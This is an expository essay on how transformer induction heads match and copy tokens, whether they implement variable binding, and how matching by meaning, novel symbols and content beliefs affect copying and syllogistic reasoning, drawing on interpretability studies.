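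The problem disappears if the first head gives one of the matches more than three quarters of its weight. According to *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2*, three heads in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 attend almost entirely to tokens identical to the current one. The attention of one of these heads falls off exponentially with distance, which would help to single out the latest match. GPT-2 learned its position vectors, so the calculation with sines and cosines is only an illustration.

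Direct evidence for this route is limited. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the same small GPT-2 handles sentences in which a name occurs twice. It found two heads that attend from the second mention to the first, and proposed that they copy the position of the first mention. The researchers did not check whether the heads' value-output matrices copy position vectors.

Many models can't use this route in its simple form. Elhage and colleagues' models add position only when they compute queries and keys, so their value vectors contain no positional information to pass on. Rotary encoding also leaves position out of the value vectors. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* mentions that a model might work out positions itself and use them this way, but reports no evidence that any does.

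### What the induction score measures

In larger models, researchers usually identify induction heads by scoring heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens instead of tracing the circuit. For each token in the repetition, they measure how much attention a head gives to the token that followed that token's first occurrence, and average the results. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to.

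This test of content-independence comes close to renaming the tokens. Any two sequences of 64 different tokens are renamings of each other, so a head whose score stays high over many random sequences can't depend much on which tokens they contain. But the score is an average, so it can hide exceptions. Some researchers count any head with a score above 0.3 as an induction head, and a head could pass that threshold by matching 40 percent of tokens perfectly and ignoring the rest, like the head that Bietti and colleagues trained on fixed triggers. Reporting the score separately for each token would show whether a head does this.

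The score provides little evidence about replacements that merge tokens, because random tokens seldom coincide. If 64 tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any two match is about 4 percent. A text such as A B A D A, which distinguishes step 1 of the scale from step 2, hardly ever occurs in such a test.

A head could even get a perfect score without comparing anything. If the sequence has 64 tokens, the correct position is always 63 places back, so a head that always attends 63 places back would find it. To rule this out, researchers have to vary the length of the sequence or the distance between the copies.

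The attention part of the score also doesn't measure what the head passes on. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that translates between languages, which scored 0.85 for attending to the right position in random text but 0.20 for copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right position but lowered the logit of the token there.

Finally, random text may not bring out what a head normally does. The post *some common confusion about induction heads* argues that the score detects a behaviour but doesn't establish that the circuit Elhage and colleagues traced produces it. It suggests that some heads do complicated things with ordinary text and default to induction on random tokens, which give them nothing else to use. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, for example, later heads use the output of induction heads as information about position. The post also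 reports heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores.

### A language model with built-in copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives a language model an extra output that can copy tokens directly. This output compares a query from the current position with keys from all positions up to that point, as an attention head does, but it doesn't pass a value vector through a learned matrix. Instead, it adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token and uses the total as that token's probability. The model learns when to rely on this output and when to use its ordinary predictions.

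Here the copying step is independent of content by design. If the weights are 0.6 on B and 0.3 on D, replacing both tokens with X gives X a probability of 0.9, provided the weights stay the same. The rule would also work for a token the model had never copied. However, the weights come from learned queries and keys, so replacing tokens can still change them.

Godey and Artzi counted induction heads using a score threshold of 0.3 on random sequences of 64 tokens repeated once. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with built-in copying had only 4. Yet the models with built-in copying that could attend to distant text predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary models got worse as the copies moved further apart, and with 1,024 tokens in each half, one of them did worse than assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.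 The number of induction heads is a poor guide to how well a model copies, partly because the score measures only attention heads, and in the models with built-in copying another component does most of the copying.

Another of their experiments required no matching. Each sequence consisted of one randomly chosen symbol repeated, so the model only had to copy what it had just read. Models with the ordinary output alone had more trouble as the vocabulary grew, and reached 34 percent accuracy with 512,000 symbols. Models with built-in copying solved the task at every vocabulary size.

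Godey and Artzi trace the difficulty to the ordinary output layer, which has to score the whole vocabulary from a vector of 576 numbers and passes back less than 1 percent of the gradient, measured by its norm. Copying is therefore harder to learn with a larger vocabulary, as one would expect if training has to fill in a table instead of finding a single procedure. When they trained models on individual bytes, with a vocabulary of 257, built-in copying brought no improvement.

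## Does the induction circuit supply a variable?

Millière and Buckner argue that the circuit does something close to what a variable does. It can continue a sequence that never occurred in the training data, so it doesn't depend on memorised statistics about which words follow which. The previous-token head stores A in a particular subspace of the residual stream, and it would store any other token there in the same way. They therefore compare this subspace to a variable whose value is the stored token, and see some analogy between indirect addressing and the way the induction head later reads the subspace. They conclude that the circuit keeps storage separate from use, as computation over bound variables requires.

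Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, calls this a "fuzzy" form of variable binding because the subspaces don't always behave like discrete memory slots. A role is therefore independent of what fills it only to a degree. Millière uses this against the classicist reply that a network with variables has merely implemented a language of thought, a system of symbols that thinking supposedly uses. Millière argues that if fuzzy binding were enough for a language of thought, the hypothesis that we have one would become trivial.

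Programs distinguish a variable's name from the value bound to it, and Wu and colleagues found separate subspaces for the two in a model they trained on short programs. The induction circuit also keeps two separate items at each position, the token itself and a record of the previous token, but it is less obvious which is the name and which is the value.

### The record as the variable

Dropping the punctuation from a short program might leave the text x 5 y 3 x. After the previous-token head has run, the stream contains the following:

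| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | 5 | y | 3 | x |
| Record | none | x | 5 | y | 3 |

Millière and Buckner describe the record as the variable and the token stored in it as the bound value, so the bound value at position 2 is x. The induction head finds this position by comparing the current token, x, with the records, so it needs the bound value to find the variable. If we overwrote the record with z, the head would no longer attend there. The head also returns the 5 at that position rather than the bound value. By contrast, the statement `print x` starts from a name and returns whatever value is bound to it.

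One can defend their description by writing the circuit as a program:

for each earlier position j: if record[j] = current token, output token[j]

This program reads each record by its location, then compares its contents. The induction head does much the same, because its key matrix reads the same directions of the residual stream at every position. Variables can be used for comparison, so the subspace formed by these directions resembles one. However, it holds a separate record for every position, like a column in a table, and the circuit uses these records only to choose where to attend and never outputs their contents.

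Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe another circuit, which does output the record. Its anti-induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and returns the record stored there. In the text x 5 y 3 y, an induction head would return 3, the token after the first y, and an anti-induction head would return 5, the token before it. For the anti-induction head, y serves as a name and the record as its bound value. If 8 replaced 5, the head would still find the first y but would return 8. The subspace therefore fits Millière and Buckner's description better in this circuit than in the one they discuss.

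Their comparison with indirect addressing is also loose. In Gallistel's account, one cell contains the address of another. The x recorded at position 2 is a label in the same place as the 5, not its address. The other possible route to induction comes closer, because its first head passes on the position of the earlier x.

### The repeated token as the name

Alternatively, A is the name and B is the value bound to it. In x 5 y 3 x, the head matches the current x with the x recorded at position 2, and the copying step passes on the 5. If we change the 5 to 8, the head still attends to position 2 and returns 8. On this reading, the head matches on the name, as dereferencing requires.

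Ordinary program text complicates this because the token before 5 in "x = 5" is the equals sign. When x appears again, the circuit predicts "=". Once the text reads "x =", the current token matches the preceding token recorded at every assigned value in the program, whichever variable the value belongs to. To retrieve the value of x, the circuit has to match two tokens in a row, as some induction heads do, or record the token two places back.

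Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) avoided the problem in *Assign and Add* by leaving the equals sign out of assignments. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on texts such as "c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =", where the answer is 36 (sums are modulo 59). The first head stores each variable's name at the position of the number that follows it. At the final equals sign, it also gathers the two items to be added. From there, the second head finds the number whose stored name matches the variable in the sum, and a feed-forward block does the addition.

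The input to this block was almost the same whether a number came from a variable or was written directly in the sum. Exoo and colleagues had also excluded about 30 percent of all number pairs from training, in every form, and the model added such pairs with 99.4 percent accuracy. An operation that works for any bound value can therefore follow a lookup of this kind.

### The six requirements

The two descriptions fare differently on what classical theories ask of variables:

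| Requirement | The record is the variable | A is the name, B the bound value |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation for every bound value | For storing it, but not for finding it | Yes, if the copying step covers every token |
| Name distinct from bound value | Only if the position counts as the name | Within each pair, but any token can be either |
| Reassignment | No, a record stays as it is | Only if something favours the latest pair |
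| Storage separate from use | Yes | Yes |
| Indirection | No | One step per lookup |
| Two variables with the same value | Possible, but the search can't tell them apart | Yes |

The circuit meets the demand for separate storage. It writes each record before it is needed, and the record stays whether or not x appears again. A new pair adds positions to the stream without changing the weights, so the memory can grow without rewiring, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, up to the longest text the model can process.

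Two variables can also share a value if A is the name. In x 5 y 5, the first 5 carries a record of x and the second carries a record of y, so each name leads to its own copy of the value.

Names and values are harder to keep apart, because the circuit treats every two neighbouring tokens as a pair. The text x 5 y 3 binds x to 5 and y to 3, but it also binds 5 to y. This does no harm until a value is itself a name. Take the program `x = 5; y = x; print x`, shortened to

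x 5 ; y x ; x

Two tokens, the 5 and the second semicolon, have x as their recorded predecessor. The circuit doesn't distinguish using x from assigning a value to x, so it divides its attention between the two tokens, even though the assignment to y should not affect x.

In indirection, some values are also names. If `w` stands for `j` and `j` stands for `k`, the text is `w j ; j k ;` and looking up `w` correctly returns `j`. Looking up `j` then finds both `k` and the semicolon after the first `j`. A larger network can learn to overcome such problems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on k-hop induction, which chains several induction lookups. The models also worked on sequences longer than those in training.

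### Giving x a new value

A computer running `x = 5; x = 7; print x` prints 7. In the shortened text, x 5 x 7 x, both numbers have x as their recorded predecessor, so the head divides its attention equally between them, as in A B A D A. It raises the scores of 5 and 7 about equally rather than returning their average, 6.

Marcus's driver, who usually parks in lot L but used lot E this morning, shows why this matters. As a text, the parking history might be

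car L car L car L car E car

With a match score of 5, plain matching puts about 74 percent of the attention on L and 25 percent on E. On this test, the circuit behaves like a habit rather than one of Marcus's registers.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives one construction that returns the token that most recently followed the current token, and another that returns the token that most often followed it. Both start from a record of the preceding token. The first also needs a rule that chooses the rightmost of several equal matches, and ordinary softmax has no such rule.

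A head could favour later matches by subtracting a penalty for distance, say 2 per position. In x 5 x 7 x, the 7 is two positions nearer than the 5, so its score is higher by 4 and it gets about 55 times the weight. But if the only assignment to x was 1,000 positions ago, the penalty is 2,000, and the match has to score more than 2,000 before the penalty to beat the current position. A penalty that levels off with distance avoids such large scores, but it hardly separates two neighbouring assignments that are both far back.

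The model can't erase the old value either. The causal mask stops later positions from changing the residual stream at earlier ones, so the record at the 5 remains after the model reads the 7. The mask also means that a model can mark an assignment to x as the first when reading it, but never as the last, because x may get another value later.

### Single, first and last occurrences

Veitsman and colleagues tested whether models can make these distinctions. In their retrieval tasks, the model reads a string followed by a query token and has to return the token next to an earlier occurrence of the query. The query occurs once in the string in some tasks and several times in others, where the model has to use either the first occurrence or the last. For example, if the string is c8r5r5r3r6r0 and the query is r, the token after the first r is 5 and the token after the last is 0. Using the last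 occurrence amounts to the reassignment test. In other tasks, the model copies a whole string, forwards or backwards, with or without repeated tokens.

Their predictions come from a version of C-RASP, a formal language for describing what transformers compute, that includes some information about position. Its programs count things, such as how many earlier positions hold a 5 directly after an x. Earlier researchers had proved that if a task has such a program, an idealised form of training produces a transformer that also works on longer inputs. Veitsman and colleagues found programs for retrieval from single and first occurrences, and proved that none exists for last occurrences. Copying has a program only if no token repeats. In this theory, returning the token before the query is exactly as hard as returning the one after it.

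The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 characters and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It made no errors when retrieving from single or first occurrences, or when copying strings without repetition. Its accuracy fell on the tasks that have no program. Small transformers trained from scratch on strings of up to 50 characters showed the same pattern on strings of up to 150. These results include only training runs that had mastered the shorter strings, so the failures reflect poor generalization to longer ones.

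Pretraining on ordinary text changed the results unevenly. Veitsman and colleagues prompted Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using strings of 10 to 50 characters and five worked examples. When the query occurred several times, the models did poorly even if they only had to use the first occurrence, a task that is learnable according to the theory. Yet they copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly. One likely reason is that when copying, a model can match several preceding tokens at once, which often identifies the right place, whereas a retrieval query is only one token.

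The models did make errors when copying longer texts, in this case about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler. The errors began almost exclusively after tokens that had more than one successor earlier in the text. In one case, a sentence ended in "magnam", but the model continued with "velit" because that word had followed "magnam" elsewhere, and so added text that didn't belong there. Chance doesn't explain the pattern, because among the distinct tokens in each paragraph, those with one successor were at least as common as those with several. Even the smaller models copied passages of the same length from new research papers without errors, so these errors may be rare in meaningful text.

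Pretrained models were also consistently better at returning the token after the query than the one before it, though the theory predicts no difference. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and the reverse held for the anti-induction heads. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, and the difference between the directions largely disappeared. Pretraining thus seems to favour heads that search the records over heads that return their contents.

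The lack of a C-RASP program doesn't prove that transformers can't learn to return the latest value. Veitsman and colleagues note that transformers can in principle perform all of these tasks. Altabaa and colleagues add that C-RASP treats attention as a plain average over earlier positions and leaves out content-dependent attention. It wrongly predicts, for instance, that k-hop induction is hard. They also found that a model's position encoding strongly affects whether it works on longer inputs, and that different tasks need different encodings. Still, when they compared seven theories with experiments, predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy.

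### Reassignment in large language models

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a reassignment test on 39 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They gave each of 46 categories a series of values, so that "visual art" might first stand for impressionism and later for baroque, and interleaved the updates to different categories. With three values per category, the models gave the latest value correctly 94 percent of the time on average. With 300, they did so only 3 percent of the time, though they could still give the first value 25 percent of the time.

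Of the wrong answers about the latest value, 56 percent were earlier values of the same category, and only 0.7 percent were values from another category. Most of the rest gave no value at all. The models seldom confused one name with another but often failed to choose the current value, as one would expect if they can match names but have trouble favouring the latest match.

Even so, the test measures whole models, so it doesn't show whether they used induction heads. The studies also disagree about which old values the models return after few updates. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found mostly values from just before the latest one, while Chattaraj and Raj found mostly early ones.

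Models differed greatly. On a score that combines all difficulty levels and has a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170 for latest values, while OpenAI's o1 reached only 22, despite being the best at recalling first values. The number of parameters didn't predict the score. Some models have evidently learned to favour the latest value, even over many updates, so language models can do better than plain matching.

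### Bindings without patterns

Another objection is that the circuit handles particular tokens, not abstract roles. The infants in Marcus's study learned a pattern in which the third syllable repeats the first, so "wo fe" should be followed by "wo". The induction circuit can't predict this, because it retrieves what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and "fe" has not occurred before. It has no representation of "first syllable" that applies across sentences.

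*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes standard induction heads, which work on representations of the tokens themselves, from what it calls symbolic induction heads, which work on abstract variables that earlier heads have computed. It reports that the two are different heads.

The circuit's reliance on literal tokens is compatible with dereferencing, because the x in a program is also a particular symbol, and finding its value requires recognising that symbol and no other. The objection does succeed, however, against the claim that the circuit represents relations between variables, which Marcus also required.

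Klein (2025) raises a more general doubt about transformers in *What do Language Models Model?*, arguing that human language depends on computational formats that are more than linear and that transformers support linear ones at best. If this is right, it limits what transformers can do with variables, but they could still have them, since a flat list of names and values is enough to run `x = 5; print x`.

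### What Shea's notion settles

Shea's notion of non-content-specific computation applies to the circuit whichever item we call the name. The circuit returns 5 for x and 3 for y because the text paired them that way, and nothing about x or 5 in particular makes the step correct. By contrast, a stored habit of following "peanut" with "butter" is right only because of facts about those two words.

The classification is safest for texts such as programs, where a pairing is meant to hold later in the text. In ordinary English, the circuit follows the same procedure for every token, but how often it is right depends on the token. The word that followed one "the" is a poor guide to the word that will follow the next "the", while the second half of an unusual name nearly always follows the first. Shea's definition requires outputs that are at least likely to be true when the inputs are, so the circuit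 may meet it for some tokens and not for others.

The notion also doesn't require an exact match. In Millière and Buckner's own account, the induction head attends to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one. Shea's game-playing system likewise weights stored screens by similarity and still qualifies. Looking up a variable in a program does require an exact match, and it would be an error to return the value of x1 for x2 because the names look alike.

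Shea's definition also doesn't require a new value to replace an old one. The game-playing system averages over everything an action has earned before, much as plain matching adds up all the places where the car has been. Both procedures treat all contents alike, as does one that returns only the latest value. So a circuit that finds the car in this morning's lot and one that looks for it in the usual lot are equally non-content-specific.

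## Do trained heads match on identity or on meaning?

A circuit that checks only whether tokens are the same or different can copy random characters as easily as a line of verse. People find verse easier, because they can copy it several words at a time but have to copy random characters one by one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have separate attention heads for these two ways of copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the idealised circuit. Concept induction heads copy a whole word, even if the model's vocabulary splits it into several tokens.

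### Copying tokens and copying words

The researchers looked for both kinds of head in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which consists of "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens followed by one of these words, then the same random tokens again. The researchers took one head's output at the point just before the word was due to reappear and inserted it into a second run, where the first half of the text was different and so offered nothing to copy. The text of the second run supplied the "w". If the inserted output made "ax" more likely, the head had probably carried information about the whole word, since a head that copies single tokens would have passed on only "w". To find token heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the very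 next token.

Few heads ranked high on both measures. When Llama-2 was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window". Its concept heads attended to "ane", because models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. The models read a list of ten words and had to complete a second list, which contained translations, synonyms or antonyms of the words, or simply the same words again. Llama-2 gave the clearest results:

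| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Worse | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2 paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. It shortened "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as a single line with the same effect.

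Another experiment tested whether concept heads carry meaning independently of language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2 translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

The two kinds of head were less cleanly separated in Pythia and OLMo-2. Disabling Pythia's token heads also damaged translation, perhaps because Pythia was trained far less than the other models and its two kinds of head had not fully separated. Disabling OLMo-2's concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. But later work supports the distinction. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence of a localisable route for copying concepts in texts that pair occupations with pronouns. *Retrofitting Unbounded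 Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that literal copying matters in ordinary prose too. In its tests on novels, the 40 heads whose attended text best predicted the next token all did so by copying what had followed the current token earlier in the text.

Token heads are compatible with the idealised circuit, but concept heads fail the renaming test. Renaming "w", "ax" and "wing" as three arbitrary tokens leaves no word to copy. The failure is in the copying step, which the idealised circuit places at step 1 of the scale. The experiments provide less evidence about matching, because the two lists were numbered. A model could have found the seventh word by matching the number 7 literally and then copied that word's meaning.

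On Shea's definition, concept copying may still be non-content-specific. Once a model has a vector for a word's meaning, it can move that vector elsewhere by the same operation for "child" as for any other word. The model needs specific knowledge for the earlier step of getting from "w", "ax" and "wing" to a bird.

### Splitting a score into features

Researchers at Anthropic have looked directly at what heads match on. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's score is a product of two residual-stream vectors and a fixed matrix M. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning. If the stream at the current position is f₁ + f₂ and the stream at an earlier position is g₁ + g₂, the score before scaling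 is

f₁ᵀMg₁ + f₁ᵀMg₂ + f₂ᵀMg₁ + f₂ᵀMg₂

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the largest terms show why the head scored that position highly. In practice, the score also includes terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features don't capture.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the idealised circuit, the second "Aunt" would match a record, stored at "Sally", that the previous word was "Aunt". The heads that mattered here instead seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles.

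To test this, the researchers selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads and, in those heads, removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" from only the attention score calculation. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The earlier heads that recorded "Aunt" at "Sally" also depended on meaning. Their scores came mainly from pairing a feature for first names with one for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The previous-token head in the idealised circuit would use neither feature. However, Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, so they don't show how much it contributed to the scores.

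Literal matching occurs alongside matching by meaning. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" pairs with one for "token after Mary", while a feature for names of aunts and uncles pairs with itself. Each pair contributes separately to the attention score, and pairs that mix the literal features with the aunts-and-uncles feature contribute little.

Suppose these matches add 3 and 2 to the score of "Sue", and four other positions score 0. "Sue" then gets about 97 percent of the attention. If we renamed every word so that nothing suggested an aunt, only the literal match would remain, and its share would fall to 83 percent. A head like this would usually still find the right token, but its attention weights would vary across texts with the same pattern.

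### Rhymes, relatives and cities

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in the same model on a wide range of text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. The paper found heads that match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, and words across languages.

In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The position at "gleam" had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the line break had a feature for following an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. It differed from the idealised circuit only in matching sounds instead of identical tokens, whereas concept heads differ in what they copy.

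A head that matches rhymes fails the renaming test for tokens, because swapping "dream" with "brick" would break the match. But if it treats all vowel sounds the same way, it is testing for sameness between sounds instead of tokens. Shea's definition could easily include such a head, because the procedure would be right for the same reason whatever the sound. A head that looks for an aunt's name after "Aunt" is closer to the one that links "in" with "keep", because it relies on a fact about one particular word.

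Some heads match on facts about the world. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The vectors for a country and its own cities were somewhat similar in the residual stream, but the head's query and key matrices reversed this, giving them an average cosine similarity of −0.47. The head could not single out the foreign city if the cities had arbitrary names.

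Kamath and colleagues found heads that respond to whether two things fit together. When Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query reduced this attention, increased attention from a second group of "discordance heads", and changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They can work on such different subjects only because training has taught the model which colours suit bananas and which numbers are five apart.

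These case studies show that matching by meaning occurs, but they don't show how common it is. They also show that a plausible description of a head can be wrong for some inputs. Haiku splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and examples suggested that one early head links the two parts for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried all the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a more systematic approach. It separates the space in which a head compares queries with keys into parts that have simple interpretations. In large language models, it finds parts for semantic categories and others for binding.

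### Comparing new symbols

All these heads deal with tokens the model saw in training. A stricter version of the renaming test uses tokens it has never seen. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) study this with template tasks in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* A template is a string with wildcards, which can stand for any symbols as long as different wildcards get different symbols. If the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1, the training data might be AA and BB, labelled +1, and AB and BA, labelled −1. A model that has learned the rule should then label CC +1 and CD −1, even though it has never seen C or D.

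A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, fails at this however much data it gets. It treats two strings as similar only if they have the same symbol in the same place. CC shares no symbols with AA or AB, so the training data don't favour either label for CC.

Attention also compares the symbols within a string. If different symbols have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the dot products form these tables:

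| | AA | AB | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol with first, second | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Second symbol with first, second | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The tables for AA and CC are identical because the table depends only on which symbols are the same. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide transformer can learn any task of this kind and apply it to new symbols, provided no string fits two templates. The transformer needs many training examples, and no symbol may be much more common than the rest. They conclude that Marcus was right about fully connected networks, but that his criticism doesn't apply to transformers.

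The proof covers a one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final layer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training always finds the general rule. It also covers only tasks whose answer is a number, such as +1 or −1.

### Copying new symbols

Copying is harder because the answer is itself a new symbol. In the simplest task, a model reads one symbol and has to output it. With a single position, the attention weight is always 1, so success depends on C, the matrix that determines what a head passes on. Training on symbols A and B changes C mostly along the directions of their vectors. If these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), C might become

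1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 0

This matrix returns A for A and B for B, but it returns only zeros for a new symbol D whose vector is (0, 0, 1). Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that early training helps less and less with unseen symbols as the vectors have more dimensions, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other.

The remedy is to replace C with C + bI, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b is a single learned number. Training on A and B can raise b, which also helps with D. If b is 1, D comes back as D. The extra term applies the same procedure to every token, which an ordinary head can only approximate with separate entries.

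They make a similar change to matching by adding *aI* to *M*. This adds *a* times the dot product of the two residual-stream vectors, so it favours positions that hold the same token. It would help a head find an earlier copy of A, but it wouldn't directly help an idealised induction head, which compares the current token with a record written in different directions.

The changes cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. They also slightly improved a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, while adding 288 parameters to its 117 million. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.0 to 60.5 on a small dataset and from 16.8 to 16.4 on a larger one. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already have matrices with a strong diagonal, similar to the added identity matrix. This may be why pretraining helped GPT-2 learn to tell αβα from αββ, the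 two patterns that Marcus's infants distinguished.

### When new symbols look alike

Nevena Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that better copying isn't enough when a problem contains several new symbols. They trained small ten-layer transformers on logic problems with rules such as "if A then B". The models had to write out each reasoning step, which required copying the symbols. The researchers then replaced some or all of the symbols with tokens that had never appeared in training.

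Ordinary transformers failed even with one new symbol, which they ignored or replaced with a familiar one. The researchers added heads that pass on the input tokens' own vectors, an approach similar to Godey and Artzi's built-in copying. With enough variety in the training symbols, these models could handle one new symbol but still failed when all of them were new.

The reason lies in the vectors that the final layer uses to score tokens. Training steadily lowers the scores of tokens that never occur, which pushes all their vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters a little at each step, also shrinks the differences between them. Lazić and colleagues prove, for a simple form of training, that each step multiplies the distance between two unused tokens' vectors by at most

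1 − η(λ − r²p)

Here η is the training step size, λ is the weight decay strength, r is the maximum length of the final layer's input vectors, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned that these tokens don't occur, p is close to 0 and the distance shrinks. The same collapse occurred in experiments with a more common training method.

Many models use the same vectors to read tokens as to score them, so the new symbols are also nearly identical as inputs. Renaming A and B as two different new symbols is therefore close to replacing both with the same one. A circuit at step 2 of the scale is expected to fail under that replacement, because even a perfect comparison can't separate vectors that are almost the same. The failure therefore doesn't show that the circuit's matching is specific to familiar content.

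Models whose token vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values generalised to problems with only new symbols. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also led to this generalisation when there was enough variety or the models had the copying heads.

Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 deliberately unused tokens, show a milder collapse. In the smallest model, the unused tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the averages are 0.24 and 0.01. When fine-tuned on logic problems, the smallest model took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy if the symbols were unused tokens, but fewer than 500 if they were letters or adjectives.

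### Beliefs in a reasoning circuit

What a model knows about familiar tokens can affect steps that should depend only on form. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The answer is C, but induction favours B because B followed "A are" earlier.

They found that some heads do push the model towards B, the wrong answer, in this way. Other induction heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 then lowers the score of B. Later heads carry C, the correct answer, to the end of the text.

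To test the circuit, the researchers measured how far the model's score for C exceeded its score for B. They called the circuit necessary if disabling its heads reduced this difference, and sufficient if those heads alone restored it.

| Content | Example of premises | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | Yes | Yes |
| Words, true premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | Yes | Yes |
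| Words, false premises | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | Yes | No |

The circuit also kept the same role when letters were replaced with numbers and "all … are" with "each … is". This consistency across a wide range of contents is evidence for a shared procedure.

But beliefs affected the result. The choice between B and C shouldn't depend on what A is. Changing A to another letter left the lead almost the same on average, while changing the corresponding word, such as "men", reduced it by 0.66, about three times the original lead. The effect varied greatly between examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads outside the circuit bring in knowledge of the world, which interferes with the reasoning. This explains the effect of changing the subject better than it explains the last row of the table. If the other heads only interfered, disabling them should have helped with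 false premises, so some of them may contribute to the right answer.

The model also reasoned poorly, choosing C over B in only 67 percent of cases of this form. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient, and favoured the right answer, in only four of the 15 valid forms the researchers tested. Qwen2.5, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 100 percent of the time with letters, 99 percent with true premises and 90 percent with false ones.

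Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found similar effects when they asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether syllogisms were valid. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion, but only 61 percent of valid ones with a false conclusion. Inside the models, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that separates "true" from "false", with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models they examined most closely. Adding the direction for truth could change a model's judgement of validity.

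A competition in 2026 asked for systems that judge validity without this bias. The competition used 960 syllogisms and penalised systems whose accuracy depended on how believable the content was, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a strong content effect in a model with 4 billion parameters, and had the model translate syllogisms into formulas for a separate logic program to check. The program does not use the meanings of the terms, but the model can still mistranslate the syllogisms.

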